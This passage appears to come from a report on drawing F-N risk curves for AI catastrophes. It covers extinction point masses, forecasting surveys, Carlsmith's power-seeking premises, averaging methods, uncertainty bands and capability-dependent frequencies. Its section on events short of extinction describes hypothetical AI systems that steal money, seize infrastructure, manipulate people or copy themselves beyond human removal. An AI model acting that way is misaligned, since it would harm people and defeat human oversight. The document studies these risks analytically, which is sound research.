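If the analyst draws the point mass as part of the curve, F(N) is correct everywhere, but the floor makes changes in smaller risks hard to see. The invented cyber curve has a frequency of 0.00005 a year at 10,000 deaths, and adding the point mass raises it to 0.00015. If better defences prevented four-fifths of those attacks, the total would fall only to 0.00011, a drop of less than 3 millimetres on a plot where each factor of ten takes up 2 centimetres. On an axis that stops at 10,000 deaths, like the one Hong Kong used for its disinfection facilities, a reader also couldn't tell extinction from an accident with 10,000 deaths, because the flat stretch would look the same for both.

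A separate bar beside the curve keeps the smaller risks readable. But the curve then understates F(N), and the area under it leaves out more than 99 per cent of the profile's expected deaths. The bar's height is also arbitrary, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. At a scale of 2 centimetres per factor of ten, a bar for one in 10,000 is 4 centimetres tall if the axis starts at one in a million and 10 centimetres if it starts at one in a billion.

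The third option is to take extinction off the plot and give it its own probability limit, as Russell does. Such a limit can also cover a permanent loss of self-government, which a graph of deaths can't show. However, a separate limit hides how extinction compares with other disasters. A system that might kill 7 billion people but leave survivors would pass the extinction limit, so someone would also have to check it against the F-N curve.

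The bar seems the best default, provided the analyst states the expected deaths with and without it and includes in the curve any loss-of-control events that leave survivors.

### Events that stop short of extinction

There could be many loss-of-control events short of extinction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) expects that AI systems might steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale before humans contain them. Each failure could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements that make the next one less likely. He also considers cases in which people can't get rid of a system, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, but confine it to a limited domain. That would be an irreversible loss of control with most people still alive. The unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in July 2026 were far smaller than these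 scenarios and killed nobody.

The best estimates of how often a catastrophe would stop short of extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast AI catastrophes of two sizes, and the table gives the medians, from a summary by Hadshar and the institute.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
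|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters considered the smaller catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as extinction by 2100, and the AI experts considered it 4 times as likely. Some forecasters argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from hunting them down, which helps to explain the gap. Others replied that an AI system might only have to succeed once.

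If AI killed at least 800 million people five times as often as it killed everyone, the floor in the illustrative profile would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year for every death toll up to 800 million. The additional events would kill an average of at least 0.0004 × 800 million = 320,000 people a year. A single point at 8 billion omits these deaths, though some might come from deliberate misuse of AI, which the tournament's question also covered. The illustrative profile keeps the single point for simplicity.

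Surveys about smaller events are harder to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the general public 35 per cent. But the forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so the figures don't isolate loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and its list of risks includes inequality and unemployment. Plotting those answers at a million deaths would therefore count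 economic losses as deaths.

### What a death count cannot express

If AI systems took over every government and killed nobody, N would be zero and the event would not appear on an F-N plot. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four outcomes: extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and AI rule that leaves people free in their private lives. The paper counts the first three as humanity failing to survive. Only extinction has an obvious place on the plot. A population can shrink over thousands of years because people have fewer children, without any event that kills them.

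A loss of self-government may not happen on a particular date either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises an argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues that many parts of society could each drift away from human influence, and that the danger comes from how those parts interact. Counting events per year is a poor way to measure such a gradual change.

At the far right of the plot, death counts also hide a difference that many philosophers consider enormous. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation could last for a very long time, but he expected most people to disagree. On the F-N plot, 99 and 100 per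 cent of humanity are less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Analysts could widen the gap by counting the people who would never be born, but the axis would then no longer show deaths, and its length would depend on a disputed ethical view.

The tournament's definition of extinction blurs this difference as well, because it allows up to 4,999 survivors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that even reducing the population that far would be very hard, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters. The forecasts don't estimate whether so few people could rebuild.

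### An event that can happen only once

An expected number of events per year makes sense for rail accidents because they can happen again, but extinction can happen only once. For a point mass at 8 billion deaths, q therefore has to mean the chance of extinction in a year given that it hasn't happened yet. Multiplying q by a long period gives impossible results. If q is 0.0001, the expected total over 20,000 years would be two extinctions and 16 billion deaths, from a population of 8 billion. The chance of extinction in that time is 1 − exp(−2), or 86 per cent.

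Forecasters usually give one probability for a whole period. To convert a probability P over T years into a constant annual rate, the analyst reverses the formula for at least one event:

q = −ln(1 − P) / T.

A 5 per cent chance over 20 years gives an annual rate of 0.0513 / 20 = 0.00256, or about 0.26 per cent. Simple division gives 0.25 per cent, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

The length of the period matters much more. If the 5 per cent covers a century, the annual rate is 0.05 per cent, and if the forecaster names no period, there is no rate to plot. Spreading the risk evenly over the period is also often a bad assumption. The superforecasters' medians imply an annual rate after 2050 that is more than 500 times the rate before 2030.

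Conversely, the invented rate of 0.0001 a year amounts to a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction over 20 years and a 1 per cent chance over a century.

### Where estimates of q come from

Analysts cannot estimate the probability of 8 billion deaths by extrapolating from the record of AI deaths. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such a trend line would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current AI and not the future systems people worry about. Estimates therefore come from asking people how likely extinction is, or from dividing that question into steps and asking about each.

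The 2022 tournament was more thorough than most surveys, as its 169 participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the later dates they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates. Among AI experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent overall but 0.24 per cent in the top fifth, which consisted of five people. Hadshar and the institute caution that nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the distant future.

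The forecasts are now old, and they depended on how soon participants expected advanced AI. When the organisers asked 78 superforecasters to assume that AI could fully substitute for human labour by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent.

The institute's 2026 panel gave a median 2 per cent chance that AI kills more than 10 per cent of people by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. If extinction is a quarter as likely, as the AI experts on the 2022 panel thought, these answers imply a 0.5 to 2.5 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, or an annual probability of roughly 0.00007 to 0.0003. This calculation is crude because the two panels had different members and neither question was specific to loss of control.

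The largest survey of AI researchers asked about extinction in three different ways. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant got one of these questions:

- How likely is it that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"?
- How likely is it that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause this?
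- How likely is it that future AI advances will cause this within the next 100 years?

Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a probability above 10 per cent. But none of the three answers is a value of q, because only one question names loss of control, only one sets a period, and all three combine death with disempowerment.

When the question specified neither a period nor a cause, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so the choice of average changes the estimate by a factor of about three. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports those figures, along with a mean of 50.5 per cent on a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event before it began, though people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial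 intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It also reports answers to the question from 241 AI models, but these aren't independent evidence, since the models learned from what people have written.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith divides the question into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

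| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
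| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's chain of probabilities includes a 13.5 per cent chance that AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and he thinks that humans would stop them short of complete disempowerment in 60 per cent of those cases. Hadshar and the institute list the 13.5 per cent figure, rounded to 14, beside forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people. The two aren't comparable, because an event can cause that much damage without killing that many people. By an estimate that Carlsmith cites, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and it killed far fewer than one person in ten.

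Carlsmith's final estimate of 5 per cent can't go on the F-N plot at 8 billion deaths either, because people can be disempowered without being killed. Spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, it is about 0.1 per cent a year, ten times the invented value of q. The two would match if a tenth of such catastrophes killed everyone, but Carlsmith doesn't say what fraction would.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. His best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and using low and high values for every premise gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, and keeps his original probabilities for the others, gets 7.9 per cent.

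Cappelen and colleagues start from four ways humanity could survive. Science may fail to produce extremely powerful AI, governments may ban it, the AI's goals may be compatible with human survival, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴ = 6.25 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of destruction is 0.01 per cent, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, it is 66 per cent. Disagreement about these four probabilities can therefore change the result by a factor of more than 6,500.

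Their period is "a few thousand years". Spread evenly over 3,000 years, 6.25 per cent is about 1 in 46,000 a year. That is some 50 times lower than Carlsmith's rate, although the two headline figures are almost the same. Few people who worry about AI would spread the risk so thinly, so the conversion mostly shows that the headline figure means little without a date.

The two methods also tend to err in opposite directions. Carlsmith describes one route to catastrophe and acknowledges that others exist, so his product is a lower bound if the probabilities are right. Cappelen and colleagues list four routes to survival and leave readers to add others. Any route they missed would make their product too high. With a default of 50 per cent for each route, adding a fifth route would halve the estimated risk, so the result partly depends on how many routes someone divides survival into.

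### Whether the numbers are evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all such estimates are guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable class of past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to damage, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, those of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster still differed by at least a factor of 100 after months of discussion.

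A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates tiny risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to establish reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and still overstate tiny risks by a factor of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

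This is a convincing case against treating any published q as a measurement. But leaving the point mass off the plot has the same effect as setting q to zero, and there is no evidence for zero either. Carlsmith similarly argues that people's actions often amount to bets about the future, even when nobody has written down a forecast.

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and would halve q, the annual probability of extinction. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the safeguard is worth buying if it saves at least 1,000 lives a year on average. With a world population of 8 billion, halving q saves an average of 4 billion × q lives a year, so the safeguard breaks even when q is 1 in 4 million. A regulator who accepts this valuation but rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if q were lower than that.

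Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the risk estimate they rely on. This is reasonable as long as such policies are enough, but it gives less guidance to a regulator who must permit or forbid a particular system. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay objected that this claim requires the kind of confidence they say no one else is entitled to.

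The break-even value narrows the dispute, because the regulator only has to judge whether q is above or below 1 in 4 million. The superforecasters' median for 2100, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is 200 times higher. But if forecasters can overstate tiny risks by a factor of thousands without anyone noticing, a margin of 200 isn't enough to show that q is above the break-even value.

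## Showing uncertainty that spans orders of magnitude

A single line on an F-N plot looks equally certain whether it is based on counted events or a guess. For AI, the guess could be wrong by a factor of hundreds, so the plot has to show that uncertainty.

It helps to separate chance, which is whether an event happens this year given its frequency, from ignorance of what that frequency is. Research can reduce ignorance, but it can't remove chance. Suppose one analyst is certain that a type of attack happens 0.005 times a year, while another thinks the frequency is either 0.01 or zero, with equal probability. Both expect a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack next year, but over the next century the first gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one attack and the second gives 32 per cent. If an attack then occurs, the first analyst learns nothing about the frequency, while the second knows that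 it is 0.01.

### From one curve to a family

The standard way to plot both frequency and the uncertainty about it comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which uses "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. The trials can be imaginary. An analyst pictures running the same activity many times and recording how often each level of damage occurs. Because nobody has run those trials, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible result. Each result is a whole curve, so the plot shows a family of curves, each with its own probability.

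The two-level simulation described earlier generates such a family of curves for AI. At each death toll, the analyst finds the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the simulated frequencies, then joins the points for each percentile into a curve. If the 95th percentile curve passes through 0.001 a year at 1,000 deaths, the analyst is 95 per cent confident that F(1,000) is no higher than that.

Percentile curves are easy to misread as possible futures. Suppose an analyst thinks three cyberattack curves are equally likely. The middle one is the invented curve from the illustrative profile, and the others have exponents of 1.5 and 0.5.

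| Deaths, N | Steep curve | Middle curve | Flat curve | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0087 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.000057 |
| 1 million | 0.00000002 | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 | 0.0000035 |

The top of the band follows the steep curve at 100 deaths and the flat curve at 10,000 and above. A regulator who treated that top edge as the worst case would be preparing for both small and very large attacks to be frequent, which none of the three curves describes. For similar reasons, analysts can't simply add the percentile curves of different pathways. The ratio of the mean to the middle curve also grows with the toll, from 1.7 at 100 deaths to 7 at a million.

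Kaplan and Garrick claim that two rational people with the same evidence must draw the same family of curves. That seems too optimistic for AI, because the forecasters in the 2022 tournament remained far apart. A band on an AI curve shows one group's uncertainty, and analysts should name that group on the plot.

### Mean or median

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.0001 a year for events above some death toll. Analysts give a median estimate of 0.00001 and are 90 per cent confident that the true frequency lies between 0.0000001 and 0.001. Assume that their ignorance follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 100 either side of the median, which gives a standard deviation σ of 2.8 in natural logarithms. The mean is then

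mean = median × exp(σ²/2) = 0.00001 × 50 = 0.0005.

The median is a tenth of the limit, but the mean is five times the limit. The chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit is about 21 per cent. The next table keeps the median fixed and varies the width of the band.

| 90% interval | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000027 | 5% |
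| 0.0000001 to 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 21% |
| 0.00000001 to 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.068 | 29% |

The main argument for comparing the mean with the limit is that the mean gives the expected number of events. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the expected frequency of a given level of damage equals the probability the analyst should assign to it. Suppose a regulator is considering 1,000 unrelated technologies, each with the uncertainty in the middle row. Their medians add up to one event in 100 years, but the regulator should expect one every two years, because a few technologies will turn out to be far more dangerous than their medians. If the regulator approved them all because their medians were below the limit, the expected number of events would be five times what the limits were meant to allow.

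The median also doesn't reflect how much the analysts know. A developer that has studied its system for years and one that has hardly looked at it could both report a median of 0.00001 and pass. Under a test based on the mean, the second developer would probably fail and have a reason to study its system further.

On the other hand, the mean depends mostly on the part of the distribution that the analysts know least about. In the middle row, 88 per cent of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the frequency is above 0.001. If the analysts could rule out frequencies that high, the mean would drop to 0.000066 and the technology would pass. The true frequency also has a 92 per cent chance of being lower than the mean. A developer could fairly complain that its technology failed because the analysts chose a bell curve for convenience.

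The mean is still the better figure to compare with the limit, because a frequency limit is meant to limit the number of events. The developer's complaint is a good reason to examine the evidence for the top of the band, and to publish the median and the chance of exceeding the limit beside the mean. A stricter regulator could instead require 95 per cent confidence that the frequency is below the limit, but the analysts in the middle row have only 79 per cent.

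All of these tests are unreliable if analysts draw the uncertainty band too narrow. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 plotted the risk from nuclear reactors beside the risks from air crashes and dam failures. A review group under H. W. Lewis reported on the study to the NRC in 1978. According to Kaplan and Garrick, the group's major criticism was that the uncertainty bands on the risk curves were too narrow. In the table, analysts who report the interval in the top row when their knowledge justifies only the middle one will report a comfortable pass instead of a fivefold failure.

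### Probability boxes

Analysts who are willing to state a few percentiles, but not the shape of the whole distribution, can use a probability box, which is a pair of boundaries that contains every distribution consistent with what they have stated. On the graph, the horizontal axis shows possible frequencies, and the vertical axis shows the probability that the true frequency is no higher than each one. The boundaries are two rising lines, and the analysts claim only that the line for the right distribution runs somewhere between them.

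Without the lognormal assumption, the same three percentiles imply only that the chance of exceeding the limit of 0.0001 is between 5 and 50 per cent. Half of the probability lies above 0.00001 and 5 per cent lies above 0.001, but the analysts don't say how the 45 per cent between those values is spread. It could all lie just above 0.00001 or just below 0.001. The earlier figure of 21 per cent came from the lognormal assumption.

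The mean could be as low as 0.000055, which is within the limit. It has no upper bound unless the analysts name a highest possible frequency. If they choose 0.01 a year, the mean is at most 0.00095, almost ten times the limit. The box thus shows that the three percentiles alone don't determine whether the technology passes. But it treats every distribution inside the boundaries alike, including ones no expert would defend.

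### When the band straddles the limit

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. Kaplan and Garrick say that no risk is acceptable in isolation. They would compare the costs, benefits and risks of every option, and accept a risk only if it comes with the best one.

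The regulator could require a safeguard. If the safeguard cuts the frequency tenfold, whatever that frequency is, the whole band moves down by a factor of ten. In the example, the mean falls to 0.00005 and the 95th percentile falls to the limit, so the technology passes even the strict test. The regulator can use this approach without knowing the original frequency, as long as it has good evidence that the safeguard works equally well across the whole range.

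The regulator could also delay the decision and pay for research. If research could reveal the true frequency, there would be a 79 per cent chance of finding it below the limit. But the regulator shouldn't count on a lower mean, because the average across all possible findings is still 0.0005.

Research is most useful on the least certain input. For example, a frequency might be the product of two independent numbers, one known to within a factor of 63 either way and the other to within a factor of 7.5. The squares of the logarithms of these factors add, so the product is known to within a factor of 100. Measuring the better-known number perfectly would narrow this only to a factor of 63.

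### Bates's low-risk worlds

The choice between averages also changes estimates of extinction risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the chance that an AI system with general human-like abilities, if built, escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew a random person's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers.

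About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 per cent, while about 5 per cent gave a risk of 50 per cent or more. Bates's best estimate of 1.6 per cent comes from the geometric mean of the odds. He converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability.

Bates thinks that ordinary averages mislead because one low answer makes the whole product low and no high answer can offset it. Four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent give 1.3 per cent, and adding a sixth step at 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. He concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that it is very high if we don't. He would therefore spend much more on finding out which world we are in, and he doesn't consider a 1.6 per cent risk negligible.

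His point about skewed products is correct, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic mean is wrong. If the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however uncertain each step is. The arithmetic mean of his simulations is about 9.6 per cent, six times his headline figure, and it is the relevant number for most decisions. Suppose half of all AI systems of some type have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other half have a 49 per cent chance. On average, 25 out of 100 such systems will cause a disaster, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 9 per cent.

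Each simulation also mixes answers from people with different views. If an optimist answers 10 per cent at every step and a pessimist answers 95 per cent, their totals are one in a million and 74 per cent, with an arithmetic mean of 37 per cent. If each step instead uses one of the two answers at random, the mean drops to 2 per cent, because most simulations include several of the optimist's answers. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. In a later check, he kept each person's answers together, which raised the geometric mean to about 2.3 per cent and the arithmetic mean to about 17.3 per cent.

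The spread of the simulations reflects differences of opinion among 42 survey respondents. It measures the spread of possible worlds only if the respondents' opinions are a good guide to how much those worlds vary. Bates lists this reliance on the survey among the main weaknesses of his analysis.

### Which average to use for pooling

The geometric mean is still useful for combining opinions on the same question. Suppose two experts study the same evidence and estimate a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If each estimate is a rough guess at the same quantity, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of 1 in 100 is a sensible compromise. But if the experts hold incompatible theories, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the risk is the arithmetic mean, about 1 in 20. Disagreements about AI seem to involve rough guesses and incompatible theories, so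 an analyst should report both averages and explain the choice between them.

The averages can be very far apart. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looks for base rates in reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. One class contains species that suddenly had much greater abilities than their neighbours. The share of other species' resources that such a species takes in the equivalent of 50 years has a weighted arithmetic mean of 5.99 per cent, which is 425 times the weighted geometric mean of 0.0141 per cent.

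These figures are shares of resources such as land, so they shouldn't go on a plot of deaths. Freitas-Groff uses the share of other species that die out as a guide to the chance of human extinction. The two means for that share are 6.69 and 0.524 per cent, which is an annual probability of about 1 in 720 or 1 in 9,500 if the risk is constant over 50 years. Across all the reference classes for extinction, the averages are 3.75 and 0.032 per cent.

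The gap is so wide partly because the same fact appears in the list three times. About half of the world's large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which gives an entry of 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff also divides this share by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species, because he knows of no other ape or primate that caused extinctions. This gives entries of 6.25 and 0.11 per cent.

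A geometric mean is very sensitive to the smallest entries. If nine entries are 5 per cent and the tenth is one in 10 billion, the arithmetic mean is 4.5 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.7 per cent. An analyst could therefore change the result greatly by adding one far-fetched comparison to the list. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value.

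### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a wide band assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is correct. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

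Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious error, and a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of error adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, so the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. A smaller figure in the report would barely change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10^40. Under the same assumptions about error, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 100,000.

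A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. They also describe a safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of destroying the Earth through one mechanism below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

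After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so an error in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is danger. The hardest number in the formula to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. If that risk were one in a million instead of 1 per cent, the overall risk in the example would be only 2 in a billion.

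Ord and colleagues argue that an error in a risk estimate close to zero is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. Correcting for such errors hardly matters for moderate estimates, such as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe, because without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world.

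A second, independent argument that the risk is negligible reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong only once in a million cases. If the risk is 1 per cent when both are wrong, the error term falls to 1 in 100 million, which equals Russell's proposed annual limit for extinction. To meet that limit with a single argument, a developer would need to show that the argument had less than a one in a million chance of being wrong. It would have to be far more reliable than the published research that Ord and colleagues describe.

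## Curves that depend on capability and on the year

Using an annual frequency means assuming that one year is much like the next. This is reasonable for a chemical plant, where the same tanks and valves stay in place for decades. AI systems change within months, so a curve that fits this year's models may be badly wrong for next year's, and a ten-year average may not fit any year's models.

Analysts can instead draw a separate curve for each level of AI capability. F(N | c) is the expected number of events per year that kill N or more people if AI has reached level c. To get the curve for a particular year t, they weight each of these curves by the probability that AI is at that level in that year, and add them up:

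F(N, t) = Σ P(c at t) × F(N | c, t).

The levels must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to one. The last term includes t because the same capability can be more dangerous in one year than in another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts provides two values of F(100,000 | c): 0.3 per cent a year as a baseline and 1.5 per cent if AI passes the virology test. If there is a 30 per cent chance that AI has this ability in a given year, the frequency for that year is

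0.7 × 0.3% + 0.3 × 1.5% = 0.66%.

About two-thirds of this total comes from the 30 per cent chance that AI has the ability. Publishing only the total hides that the estimate should more than double as soon as a model passes the test.

The calculation treats 0.3 per cent as the risk without the ability. If an expert meant it as an overall forecast for 2028, the figure already includes some chance that AI passes the test by then. That chance could be at most 20 per cent, because a 20 per cent chance of a 1.5 per cent risk accounts for the full 0.3 per cent.

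AI has already passed the test, so the correct weight is 100 per cent and the formula gives 1.5 per cent. A wrong weight is easy to correct because anyone with access to the models can run the test, but nobody can check the 1.5 per cent that way.

### When the frequency rises

If the frequency changes from year to year, the chance of at least one event in T years is

P = 1 − exp(−(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T)).

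The table compares a constant frequency of 0.0001 a year with one that starts there and doubles every year.

| Period | Chance of an event, constant frequency | Chance of an event, frequency doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 years | 0.05% | 0.31% |
| 10 years | 0.10% | 9.7% |

The doubling frequency makes an event six times as likely over five years and almost a hundred times as likely over ten. These figures assume that the frequency rises in a single step each year. If it grows smoothly at the same pace, the five-year chance is 0.45 per cent.

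Suppose a regulator allows 0.001 events a year. The doubling frequency stays within this limit for four years but reaches 0.0016 in the fifth. A regulator who checks only at release would approve the system, and so would one who averages over five years, because the average is 0.00062. Averaging over a long period can also hide a short dangerous one. If the frequency is 0.01 for one year and 0.0001 for the next 99, the average for the century is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the peak.

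The window should therefore depend on how long a decision lasts. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the regulator needs a forecast only up to the next review. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it, so the regulator should use the highest annual frequency over the years when people might still use the model. For extinction, the chance over the whole period also matters, because extinction is permanent whichever year it happens.

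### What to use as the measure of capability

The variable c needs a scale. The simplest candidate is the amount of computing power used to train a model, which developers know before training ends. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already uses it to classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if they were trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year.

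A test of a dangerous skill is closer to the harm, but its scores may not show how much a model helps people cause that harm. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from models at about the level considered in the virology test. Righetti instead defines capability by how many more science graduates could make a virus with AI's help. This is a better definition for estimating risk, but checking it requires a trial with human participants, and the next generation of models may be out before the trial ends.

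The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because single benchmarks go out of date. The index combines at least four scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. According to Globaia, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Old scores can move by a few points, so analysts who tie a curve to an ECI score should record which edition they used.

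Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It reached 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the pace of progress to April 2024.

The other widely used measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs, and defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task that an AI agent would complete half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon suits cyberattacks and loss of control better than biology. Even there, a 50 per cent success rate may be the wrong standard, because it is enough for an attacker who can easily retry but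 too low for one whom defenders would catch after a single mistake.

Time horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval for the 12-hour estimate is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. If risk rose in proportion to the horizon, that interval alone would make F(N | c) uncertain by a factor of 13. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

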